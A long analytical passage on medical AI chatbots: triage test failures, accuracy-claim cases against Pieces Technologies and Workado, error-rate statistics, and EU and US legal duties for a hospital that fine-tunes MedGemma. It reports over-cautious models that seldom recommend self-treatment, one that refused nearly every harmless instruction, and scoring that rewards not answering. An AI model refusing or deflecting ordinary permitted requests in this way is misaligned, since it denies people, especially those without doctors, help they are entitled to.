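Withholding an answer in an emergency is dangerous unless the system gives the user something else, usually a message to call an ambulance. To do that, it has to recognise the emergency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, with 60 written cases in 16 variations each. The tool rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get checked within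 a day or two.

The tool showed a similar fault with suicidal users. It was less likely to refer them to the US crisis line when they described a specific plan than when they gave no details, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the number of failures researchers find depends partly on how they pose such cases. That is a reasonable criticism of the exact percentage and another reason to test with people, but it would be reckless to assume that the format explains every missed emergency.

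Separate software, like the model that screens Therabot's messages, can make routing depend less on the chatbot, and a fixed reply can at least give the right country's emergency number. The drawback is false alarms. Suppose 10,000 people use a service in a month and 100 of them have an emergency. If the software catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will direct 585 people to emergency care, and only about 15% of them will need it. If most people learn to ignore the message, it will also protect fewer of the people who need that care.

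On this evidence, a clinic whose chatbot talks to patients should start by having it ask questions before giving advice and by routing emergencies separately. Both measures address faults that researchers have observed, and neither requires a doctor for every conversation. Ratings of individual answers are promising for staff. Disclaimers and citations are worth having, but the clinic should not count either as a safeguard until it has measured how its own users respond to them.

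### People with no doctor to ask

Telling people to see a doctor doesn't help if they have none, can't afford one or live a day's journey from the nearest clinic. Excessive caution is a fault of these systems. In a study reported in HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, only a few models ever recommended self-treatment, and no case that needed only self-treatment was recognised as such by every model every time. A person told to see a doctor about a cold may lose a day's pay by going.

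How much a refusal harms a user depends on what she would do instead. The Oxford control group managed at least as well with a search engine as the other groups did with a model, so losing access to those chatbots would have done the participants little harm. But they lived in the UK, read English and could search the web. Someone who struggles with medical websites may gain much more from a chatbot that asks questions, especially a newer one.

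Poor access to care also makes wrong advice more dangerous, because nobody is likely to correct it. The Boston patients had an appointment within five days, but a woman with no appointment may act on a wrong answer for weeks. The deployer therefore owes her more testing than it owes a patient who will see a doctor anyway, and should include people in her position in its tests.

Improving the advice is better for her than removing it. The chatbot can ask about warning signs, tell her what she can safely do at home, and say which changes mean she must get help whatever the cost. If it withholds a dose, it should direct her to someone she can reach, such as a pharmacist or a free telephone line, and the deployer should call the number regularly to make sure somebody answers.

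## Stating accuracy: the Pieces Technologies settlement in Texas

A clinic that has measured its system's error rate still has to tell people what it is, and can easily mislead them with a figure. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' records for the doctors and nurses treating them. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that the model has made up. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton investigated the claim and announced a settlement in September 2024.

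According to the Texas Attorney General's press release on the settlement (2024), at least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time. The release says the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals, but it gives no figures of its own. The Attorney General's office did not answer when Healthcare Dive asked how it had conducted its investigation.

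Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure. In a statement reported in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company complained that Paxton had misrepresented an agreement that imposed no fine and did not mention the safety of its products. Pieces also pointed out that the industry had no common scale for the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries, so it had spent several years developing its own. That is a reasonable defence of developing a scale, but it also means a hospital could not know what "severe" meant unless Pieces explained it.

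No court decided who was right, so the case does not establish that the rate was false. The agreement shows what Texas thought the company should disclose. If Pieces uses an accuracy figure in its marketing, it must define the measure and disclose how it calculated the result. It must also warn its customers, including new ones, of any use of its products that it knows could cause harm. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces can ask to end it after one.

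### How many summaries the claim needs

In August 2023, a year before the settlement, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written a million summaries in seven months, with a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. The bullet points at the top of the announcement gave this rate as a proportion, "<.001". Adding a percent sign to that number would turn it into 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, which is the rate Pieces later claimed. A hospital that saw both rates could not tell whether the software had become a hundred times better or the company had changed how it measured or wrote the rate.

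Suppose reviewers check $n$ independent summaries and find no severe error. As with the Therabot trial, the highest true rate still reasonably compatible with that result (the 95% upper bound) is about $3/n$. To support the advertised rate, they would need

$$\frac{3}{n} \le \frac{1}{100{,}000} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 300{,}000$$

summaries without a single severe error. If they found one, they would need about 474,000. The 2023 claim of 1 in 1,000 would need only 3,000 clean summaries.

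Few tests of AI systems are anywhere near large enough to support claims like the later one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applied the same rule to eight public sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. A model that gave no harmful reply to any of those 2,100 prompts could still give one about once in every 700.

Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, so it had plenty to check, but reading them takes a long time. Clinical Trials Arena reports a study in which a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Looking only for severe errors would be much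 quicker, but would still take 25,000 hours at five minutes per summary.

The summaries also have to be independent. The first million covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each, and software that misreads a patient's record in one summary may well repeat the mistake in the next. If Pieces had checked one summary for each patient and found no severe errors, it could have claimed a severe error rate below 1 in 24,000.

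*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 3,000 of the 300,000 summaries were about children, the test would support a rate of only 1 in 1,000 for children, whatever the overall figure. This matters for Pieces because in 2023 it was about to introduce the software in children's hospitals.

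### How definitions and checking move the figure

A company can report very different rates for the same errors. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, examined 450 clinical notes that GPT-4 had written from consultations. TORTUS, which makes software of this kind, has published the counts. The notes contained 191 sentences with hallucinations, 84 of them major, and left out 1,712 sentences from the consultations, 286 of them major. These counts produce all of the following rates:

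| What the company counts | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with any hallucination | 191 | 1.47% of sentences in the notes |
| Sentences with a major hallucination | 84 | 0.65% of sentences in the notes |
| Sentences with a major hallucination | 84 | 19 per 100 notes |
| Major hallucinations and major omissions | 370 | 82 per 100 notes |

The model dates from early 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. But a seller could still truthfully advertise the second rate while a critic quoted the fourth. A "severe hallucination rate" also excludes omissions, which made up more than three quarters of the major errors here. A doctor may prescribe the same dangerous drug after reading that a patient has no allergies or after reading nothing about allergies.

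Companies also choose where to draw the line between severe and moderate errors. Abridge, which also writes clinical notes with AI, has its own internal scale of major, moderate and minimal. Suppose a summary gives a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg. One company might call this severe because the dose could kill, and another might call it moderate because a pharmacist would probably notice. Bednarczyk and colleagues (2026) developed a method for assessing clinical summaries that gives separate scores for how severe an error is, how easy it is to detect and how often it occurs. Separate scores are better, since a hospital can then see whether the seller considers an error minor because it is harmless or because the seller expects somebody to catch it.

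Pieces told Healthcare Dive that it chooses summaries for review at random, which is a sound method. The error rate still depends on which patients are in the pool, because a summary of a two-day hospital stay after a routine operation gives the software fewer chances for error than a summary of two months in intensive care. A physician also corrects the severe errors found in the review, so a company should state whether it counts errors before or after correction, and whether a nurse could have read the summary before it was corrected.

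Using a second AI model as the checker is harder to defend. In Pieces' process, this model looks for possible severe hallucinations in the random summaries, and a physician reviews the ones it flags. The physician can dismiss false alarms but never sees errors the model missed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harm to ask how thorough the methods for detecting it were.

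Suppose the checker reviews 300,000 summaries and flags 6,000, and physicians find no severe errors among those flagged. If the checker catches every severe error, this result supports the company's figure of 1 in 100,000. If it catches 70%, about the share the ASTRA tool caught when looking for chatbots' bad replies, the result supports only 1 in 70,000.

The company also has to know that the figure is 70%. If physicians read 3,000 of the unflagged summaries and find nothing severe, they have shown only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of such summaries contain a severe error. Planting errors for the checker to find would give a more precise estimate, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

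A checker can also make a system look worse than it is. The automatic detector in the study with the 92-minute reviews tended to overestimate the number of hallucinations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction for both kinds of mistake, using a sample that people have labelled too. If the checker flags a share $e$ of all summaries, catches a share $s$ of the faulty ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the good ones, then

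$$\text{true error rate} = \frac{e - f}{s - f}$$

With $e$ at 4%, $s$ at 60% and $f$ at 1%, the true rate is about 5.1%. The correction works for errors this common, but it is nearly useless for an error rate of 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a checker that wrongly flagged 0.1% of good summaries would produce about a hundred false alarms for every real error, and a tiny mistake in estimating $f$ would be larger than the true rate.

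*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a checker's measured reliability on one model may not hold for another. A clinic that fine-tunes its model again therefore has to retest the checker.

### Workado and the borrowed figure

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that was supposed to detect AI-written text "with 98.3% accuracy". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, said in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, that Workado had not built, trained or fine-tuned the model behind the tool. According to the complaint, students in Norway had developed the model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from tests on academic text. Workado never tested the tool on the marketing copy and other ordinary prose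 that its customers mostly submitted.

The students reported a best overall accuracy of 74.5% on non-academic text, but the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. If both figures come from the same test, and people wrote half the texts in it, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, so it rarely misclassified human writing as AI-written. A teacher worried about false accusations and an editor trying to keep out AI-written articles would draw opposite conclusions from these results, and neither could have learned much from the overall accuracy alone.

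The FTC oversimplified the results too. Chris Mufarrige, the director of its consumer protection bureau, said in the April 2025 announcement that "the product did no better than a coin toss". That is roughly true for the AI-written texts, but a coin toss would also have mislabeled half of the human-written texts as AI-written.

The FTC reports that its commissioners approved the final order against Workado by three votes to none, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit gives the date as 28 August 2025. Under the terms described in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company must have reliable evidence, sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness, for any claim about how well its detection products work. It must keep that evidence and describe it on its website within a day of making the claim. The order runs for 20 years, with some exceptions. Lawyers at Crowell &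 Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard for reliable evidence about AI was still developing, but would probably require information about how the model was trained and tested.

Text detection is not a safety-relevant field, but a hospital would repeat Workado's mistake if it fine-tuned a model for its own patients and advertised the base model's exam score.

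### What a usable statement contains

"Our medical AI is 99% accurate" is unusable because it doesn't specify the task, the patients or what counts as an error. A hospital deciding whether to buy summarising software needs something more like this (the product and the numbers are invented):

> Version 2.1 summarises adult inpatients' records in English for shift handovers. In March 2026, physicians from outside the company read 3,000 randomly chosen, uncorrected summaries from four hospitals, one per patient. We call an error severe if acting on it could cause death, lasting injury or a longer stay. Twenty-one summaries (0.7%; 95% confidence interval 0.4% to 1.1%) contained a severe error. Six included a false statement and 15 left something out. The rate was 2% for the 300 patients with kidney failure and 0.6% for the others. Our automatic checker detected 14 of the 21 errors and raised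 90 false alarms. The software produced no summary for another 40 patients. We have not tested this version on children, on maternity wards or for writing discharge letters.

The hospital can act on almost all of this. It can have staff read the full records of patients with kidney failure, and it knows that the checker misses a third of severe errors. The version number matters because products change. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in 2025 and announced plans to build its software into a new product, SmarterNotes. A hospital that buys SmarterNotes should ask for figures measured on that product.

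The statement should also mention the 40 missing summaries. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports accuracy and high-risk errors as separate rates on 200 questions. A response with no valid answer counts against accuracy but not as a high-risk error. This scoring is sensible, but it can make a model appear safer because it answers less often, so readers need to know how often it gave no answer.

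The buyer should also put the definitions into the contract. Pieces said in 2023 that it contractually guaranteed its low hallucination rate. But a hospital can enforce such a guarantee only if it can count the errors itself and both sides agree on which ones are severe.

A patient needs far less detail. A clinic whose chatbot answers questions about medicines could put this above the box where she types:

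> This chatbot can be wrong. In June our doctors checked 1,000 of its answers to adults. Four could have seriously harmed someone who followed them. Most of these left out a warning about taking two medicines together. We have not tested it for children or during pregnancy. Before you change a dose or start a new medicine, ring our pharmacist on the number below.

Publishing the figure doesn't make it acceptable. If the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month, about 40 of them could seriously harm someone. The clinic should probably fix the missing warnings before it lets patients use the chatbot.

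### Will anyone read it?

A company might object that patients will skip or misunderstand such a statement, and that a short warning would serve them better. Some evidence supports this. The FTC had the students' full results and still reduced them to a misleading comparison, so we can hardly expect a patient in pain to interpret a table of error rates any better. The Oxford participants did little better than chance when choosing among a chatbot's suggestions, so they might not have used an error rate well either.

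Other evidence suggests that accuracy figures can help. In the second trial by Qazi and colleagues, accuracy ratings improved physicians' reasoning, though this is weak evidence that they would help patients.

The objection is a good reason to keep the patient's version short and to test it. The clinic could show it to 20 patients and ask how many answers in 1,000 they expect to be dangerous, and whether they would use the chatbot for a child. If several answer wrongly, the clinic should rewrite the statement.

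The detailed version is worth including even if few users read it, because it can still protect those who don't. Workado's customers probably never looked up the students' test results, but the FTC did, and used them to show that the advertised accuracy was unsupported. Hospital buyers, journalists and researchers can check a company's claims in the same way if somebody has published the figures.

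Pieces has to define its accuracy measures only if it uses them in marketing, and Workado must have evidence only for the claims it makes, so either company could comply by publishing no accuracy figures. A clinic that measured how often its chatbot is wrong but published nothing might stay out of trouble with regulators, but its patients would have to guess the error rate.

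## A hospital fine-tunes an open model: supplier terms and European law

In the European Union, a hospital's legal duties depend mainly on what its system is for, so it cannot avoid them by not publishing accuracy figures. Several laws apply at once, and lawmakers changed one of the most important in July 2026. A hypothetical case shows how these laws apply together.

A public hospital in Portugal downloads MedGemma, Google's open medical model, in the text-only version with 27 billion parameters. It fine-tunes the model on 400,000 old triage notes, about 100 million tokens in all, and puts the result on its website under the hospital's name. Patients describe their symptoms in Portuguese. The chatbot asks a few questions and then tells them to call an ambulance, come to the emergency department, see a doctor within a few days, or look after themselves at home. (Data protection law also governs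 the use of the notes, but it is a subject of its own.)

### What Google tested and what it left to the hospital

Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* gives good reasons to choose MedGemma. The model correctly answered 87.7% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, compared with 74.9% for Gemma 3, the general model it is based on. On an African medical test, MedGemma scored 84% and Gemma 3 scored 72%, but the test had only 25 questions, so the difference was three answers.

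The safety results are much less detailed. Google tested for child safety, violent and hateful content, bias, and "general medical harms", which include inaccurate information. It reports safe performance in the first three categories but does not mention the medical one in that sentence, and it gives no figures for any of them. It also says the models rarely violated its policies. The same passage mentions audio, which MedGemma cannot process, so Google may have adapted the text from another model's card.

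Google tested MedGemma mostly with English prompts and did not evaluate it in conversations of more than one turn. A triage chatbot has to ask questions, so the hospital would be relying on an untested ability in a language that Google hardly tested. Google also warns that MedGemma may be more sensitive than Gemma 3 to the exact wording of a prompt. Nakao and Takemoto saw something similar when a single safety reminder made the smallest version refuse nearly every harmless instruction.

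Google leaves the remaining tests to developers and tells them to use data that represent the patients and equipment of the intended setting. The data should preferably be unpublished, because the model's training data may include public test questions. The hospital is well placed to follow this advice, since its triage notes are private and in Portuguese, but it must set some of them aside for testing before it trains on the rest.

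According to the card, developers should not use MedGemma's outputs to directly inform diagnosis, treatment or patient management, and should independently verify every output. HLTH (2025) reported at the release that Google had named triage and patient interviewing among the applications for which the text-only version was a starting point. These statements are compatible only if the hospital itself develops MedGemma into a triage tool before using it as one.

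### The suppliers' terms

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) also cover modified versions of the model. Offering the model's functions through a website counts as distribution, so the hospital must include Google's restrictions in its own terms of use and seek approval from health regulators where the law requires it. The hospital must not use the model in a way that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. If Google reasonably believes that a regulator may treat it as one, it can end the agreement, and the hospital must then delete both MedGemma and its own fine-tuned version. A hospital that depends on the chatbot at night therefore needs another way to help the patients who use it.

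Google supplies the model "as is". Unless the law forbids it, the hospital must compensate Google for claims over injuries resulting from the hospital's use of the model, and the two would settle any dispute in Santa Clara County, California.

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars unlicensed medical practice, misleading claims of expertise, and automated decisions in fields that affect people's well-being, such as health care. It lists the ban on automated decisions under misleading content, which makes the ban's scope unclear. A chatbot that tells a man with chest pain to stay at home has in effect made an automated decision, though the hospital could argue that the chatbot only advises and the patient decides. The hospital would be less likely to breach the policy if a nurse confirmed each result.

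OpenAI and Anthropic also disclaim liability for the accuracy of health answers and state that their consumer health products are not for diagnosis or treatment, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. Terms for professional products can be stricter. Under Airtable's *Supplemental AI Terms for Health Information*, a customer who uses OpenAI's models with protected health data may let only licensed professionals use the output. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms, reports that the terms of OpenAI's product for hospitals require independent professional judgement and prohibit using it to analyse medical images. A triage chatbot that answers patients directly would be hard to reconcile with either set of terms.

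Patients are not parties to these contracts, and a supplier may never learn that a hospital has broken one. Any protection patients have must therefore come mostly from the law.

### Does the hospital become the provider of a new model?

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and AI systems. A system is a model plus what people need to use it, such as an interface. A "provider" is roughly a body that develops a model or system and releases it, or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" is a body that uses a system in its work.

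The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must document the model and its training, among other duties. Anyone who modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or potential for large-scale harm. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

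A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. For one pass over the hospital's data, this gives

$$6 \times (27 \times 10^9) \times (1 \times 10^8) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on about 14 trillion tokens, which by the same formula took about $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and a third of that is about $7.6 \times 10^{23}$. The hospital is below the mark by a factor of about 47,000. Low-rank adaptation would reduce its total further, because the computer does not have to work out changes to the frozen weights.

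Google does not give MedGemma's training compute in the model card. If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold becomes a third of $10^{23}$ floating-point operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The hospital's fine-tuning still uses only about 1/2,000 of that.

So the hospital does not become the provider of a new general-purpose model. Even if it did, its duties would cover only the modification, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. It would have to document what it changed, but this would give little evidence of whether the chatbot recognises a heart attack.

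### Does it become the provider of a high-risk system?

The duties that matter more to patients apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the AI Act lists the triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the Commission's draft guidelines count a system that ranks patients in an emergency department as high-risk. A chatbot that assesses urgency in a mental health crisis could also qualify, while a tool that manages appointments does not. The Portuguese chatbot tells people whether to come to the emergency department, so it very probably counts as high-risk.

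The hospital could not avoid high-risk classification by writing "not for emergencies" on the page. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission takes the view that excluding high-risk uses in the terms is not enough if the provider's presentation or examples promote them. A chatbot that offers to tell people when to call an ambulance promotes emergency use. However, the draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

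Article 25 sets out three ways in which a deployer can take on a provider's duties:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The hospital would do this if it bought a finished triage product and relabelled it. MedGemma is not a high-risk system, so renaming it has no such effect.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system. This means a change that the original conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the legal requirements) did not foresee, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Fine-tuning a certified triage product could qualify, but fine-tuning MedGemma does not.
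- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. This is the closest match to what the hospital has done.

The purpose can change without any training. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to assess a few job applicants. They argue that the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the result. By the same reasoning, a hospital would become such a provider if its staff pasted patients' messages into a general chatbot to rank them by urgency.

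The hospital is a provider under the Act's ordinary definition because it built a triage system around MedGemma and put that system into service under its own name. This is true even though, strictly speaking, Article 25 concerns systems and MedGemma is a model.

### What the hospital would have to do

The hospital is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties. These are the main ones:

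| | As provider | As deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment | Assign trained staff with the authority to oversee the system |
| Accuracy | Measure it and state it in the instructions for use | Follow the instructions |
| During use | Monitor performance, correct faults, report serious incidents | Monitor use, keep logs for at least six months, suspend use if there is a serious risk |
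| Towards patients | Make clear that they are dealing with an AI system | Inform them that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them |

A public hospital must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it for a purpose listed in Annex III.

These duties include much of what earlier experiments suggest a careful deployer should do anyway, but they leave a gap in how accuracy is disclosed. The provider has to state the system's accuracy in instructions written for the deployer. A hospital that is both provider and deployer could satisfy this rule by informing itself, and the Act does not clearly require it to give patients an error rate.

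Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Someone must be able to notice a dangerous pattern and switch the chatbot off even at night, so daytime staff alone would not be enough. A nurse does not necessarily have to approve every reply.

If retraining substantially modifies the hospital's own system, the system needs a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start. A hospital that expects to update its chatbot should therefore describe the planned updates and their tests in the first assessment, though the exemption may not cover every kind of retraining.

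### What Google may have to provide

The hospital can't easily assess risks that only Google knows about. The Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, strengthens the hospital's position. Under the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), if someone else turns a company's system into a high-risk one, the company must share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

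Google has not clearly ruled that out, since it invites developers to build medical products. It could reply that MedGemma is a model, not a system. But the amended Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it. The agreement must cover the information and technical help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Google describes its health models as open-weight, not open-source, in its *Frequently asked questions*.

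The hospital could therefore ask Google for its results on medical harms and for any tests in Portuguese. The Omnibus adds fines for breaches of these duties to cooperate. However, Google may not negotiate with every hospital that downloads a free model, and its standard terms do not provide for such help.

Information also helps only if the hospital has staff who can use it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that disclosure duties do not adequately solve the problem of responsibility spread across many organisations. The paper is about AI that acts on its own, but a hospital with no machine learning staff would have a similar difficulty.

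### Medical device law and the hospital's own devices

EU law on medical devices already applies. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or predicting disease, and a chatbot that judges the urgency of symptoms probably qualifies. Google has not marketed MedGemma as a device, so the hospital would count as the manufacturer.

Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the second-lowest of the four main risk classes. It goes into a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, as it could in triage. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer normally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government to check devices.

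Hospitals have an exemption for devices that they make and use only within their own institution. The devices must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements, and the hospital must work under a quality management system, document the design, publish a declaration and review experience from clinical use. It may not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale. It must also justify why no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.

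The Portuguese hospital may struggle to meet these conditions. Companies already sell certified symptom checkers in Europe, so the hospital would have to explain why none of them is good enough for its patients. A chatbot that a patient uses on her phone at home also may not count as used only within the hospital. The exemption would fit better if a triage nurse used the same model at her desk.

The hospital exemption also affects how a device is classified under the AI Act. The European Commission explains in its draft on regulated products that, besides the uses in Annex III, the Act treats a medical device as high-risk if device law requires a third-party conformity assessment. A device under the exemption does not go through that assessment, so it seems to fall outside this category. A regulator might disagree, because the Commission also writes that a manufacturer's choice of procedure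 does not determine the risk classification.

Emergency triage would still count as high-risk under Annex III, but the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment for that category itself. On this reading, a hospital that met the conditions of the exemption could offer emergency triage without any outside body examining the chatbot first. It would still have good reason to commission an independent review, because Penda's own reviewers found no harmful advice in a system where an outside panel later found many instances of it.

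### The new dates

IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices and all other regulated products of this kind out of this part of the AI Act, to a list to which few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The final law moved only machinery. MedTech Europe, the device makers' association, wrote in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that this was not the outcome it had sought, since it wanted a single procedure under device law. Eglovitch's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Act's duties instead apply in addition to those in device law.

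Device makers did get more time. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for regulated products such as medical devices by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028. It postponed those for Annex III uses from August 2026 to December 2027. The main dates are now:

| Rule | Start |
|---|---|
| Medical device law | Already applies |
| Duty to make clear that patients are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
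| New product liability rules | Products marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses in Annex III, including emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for medical devices that need third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 |

A triage chatbot can fall into both high-risk categories, so the hospital should prepare for the earlier date. The rules may change again before then. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which duties it will limit where device law already gives equal protection. A separate proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

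The delay gives hospitals an incentive not to update their chatbots, because the Act will cover a system already in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital that launched its chatbot in 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules by avoiding significant design changes, even when a newer base model would be safer. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include this hospital's, must comply by August 2030 in any case, but that could still leave an outdated triage model in use for three years.

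### Small changes with large effects

The one-third mark can miss fine-tuning that greatly changes a model's safety, because such changes can take very little computation. Guo and colleagues showed this with 100 harmless examples. If each example had 500 tokens, training a 27-billion-parameter model on them would take about $8 \times 10^{15}$ operations, roughly 90 million times less than the mark.

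Lowering the compute threshold would not solve this. A threshold low enough to cover fine-tuning on 100 examples would cover almost every fine-tuned model, including those that became safer. Any compute threshold would also miss changes made without training. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a maintenance assistant endangers workers by retrieving outdated manuals.

Hacker and Holweg accept that compute thresholds give companies a clear line, but call them crude. They propose combining a threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured review of whether a modification creates new risks or increases existing ones. They also want two rounds of testing, in which the supplier tests the base model on standard benchmarks and whoever adapts it tests the result in its actual setting. If the hospital keeps a copy of the original MedGemma, it can ask both versions the same dangerous question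 and get some idea of where a fault came from.

Defenders of the Commission's approach can reply that rules based on use protect patients, and that the compute threshold was never meant to do so. This is largely right for the Portuguese hospital. Its chatbot is high-risk because it sorts emergency patients, and it would be even if the hospital had trained it on only 100 examples or none.

The reply works less well for someone who fine-tunes a medical model and posts it online for anyone to download. That person is far below the compute threshold and may never build a system or put one into service. The high-risk duties then fall on the hospital that downloads the model, even though the hospital may know nothing about how the developer trained it. Many of the popular medical models that researchers have tested reach users this way.

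Another gap is uses outside the lists. A supermarket's recipe bot can give advice that poisons people, but it is neither a medical device nor an Annex III system. General consumer law may apply, though the AI Act would not require the supermarket to test the recipes.

The Commission has a reasonable case for sparing most fine-tuners the duties of a model provider, since those duties would produce paperwork about the modification and few safety tests. A narrower rule would help more. It could require anyone who publishes a model for a safety-relevant field to report how the model and its base model score on the same safety tests. This would be a small burden on developers, and hospitals could see whether fine-tuning had changed a model's safety before downloading it.

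### Liability when a patient is harmed

Suppose the chatbot tells a man with chest pain to wait until Monday to see a doctor, and he has a heart attack on Sunday. Under the new Product Liability Directive, he can claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the hospital was careless. The Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, which describes the hospital well.

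A person who substantially modifies someone else's product and then puts it into service also counts as its manufacturer under the Directive. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the original maker had not foreseen and creates or increases a hazard. A small amount of training could meet that test.

Hacker and Holweg want the same modifiers to count as new providers under the AI Act and new manufacturers under the Directive. This would be simpler for companies, but dangerous if courts adopted the one-third threshold without the review of consequences. A patient injured by a lightly fine-tuned model might then find that the person who made it unsafe does not legally count as its manufacturer.

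The man still has to prove that the chatbot was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but the Directive makes this easier. Once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the hospital to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs and test results. The court presumes that the chatbot was defective if the hospital refuses, or if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he may need to show only that the chatbot was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The hospital can try to rebut each presumption, but this will be much harder if it never tested the chatbot.

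It might argue that the man's complaint is about bad information, not a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper's column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. That case concerned a printed column and the older directive. The argument is weaker for a chatbot, because its advice comes from software that is itself a product, but courts have yet to settle the point.

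Google could share the liability if MedGemma itself was a defective component. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but MedGemma probably doesn't qualify. Google might then use its licence terms to try to make the hospital reimburse any compensation it paid.

Neither Google nor the hospital can use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured man. A warning on the website may still influence what level of safety a court thinks he was entitled to expect, but it would have little effect if the same page invited him to find out whether he needed an ambulance.

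## When advice does harm: lawsuits and state laws in the United States

The United States has no single law like the European directive, so someone who blames a chatbot's advice for an injury usually sues under state law. The main rules on defective products and careless advice are older than chatbots, and courts are still working out how to apply them. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a Florida pastor in his fifties, brought a test case against OpenAI in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) sets out his allegations, which have not yet been proven.

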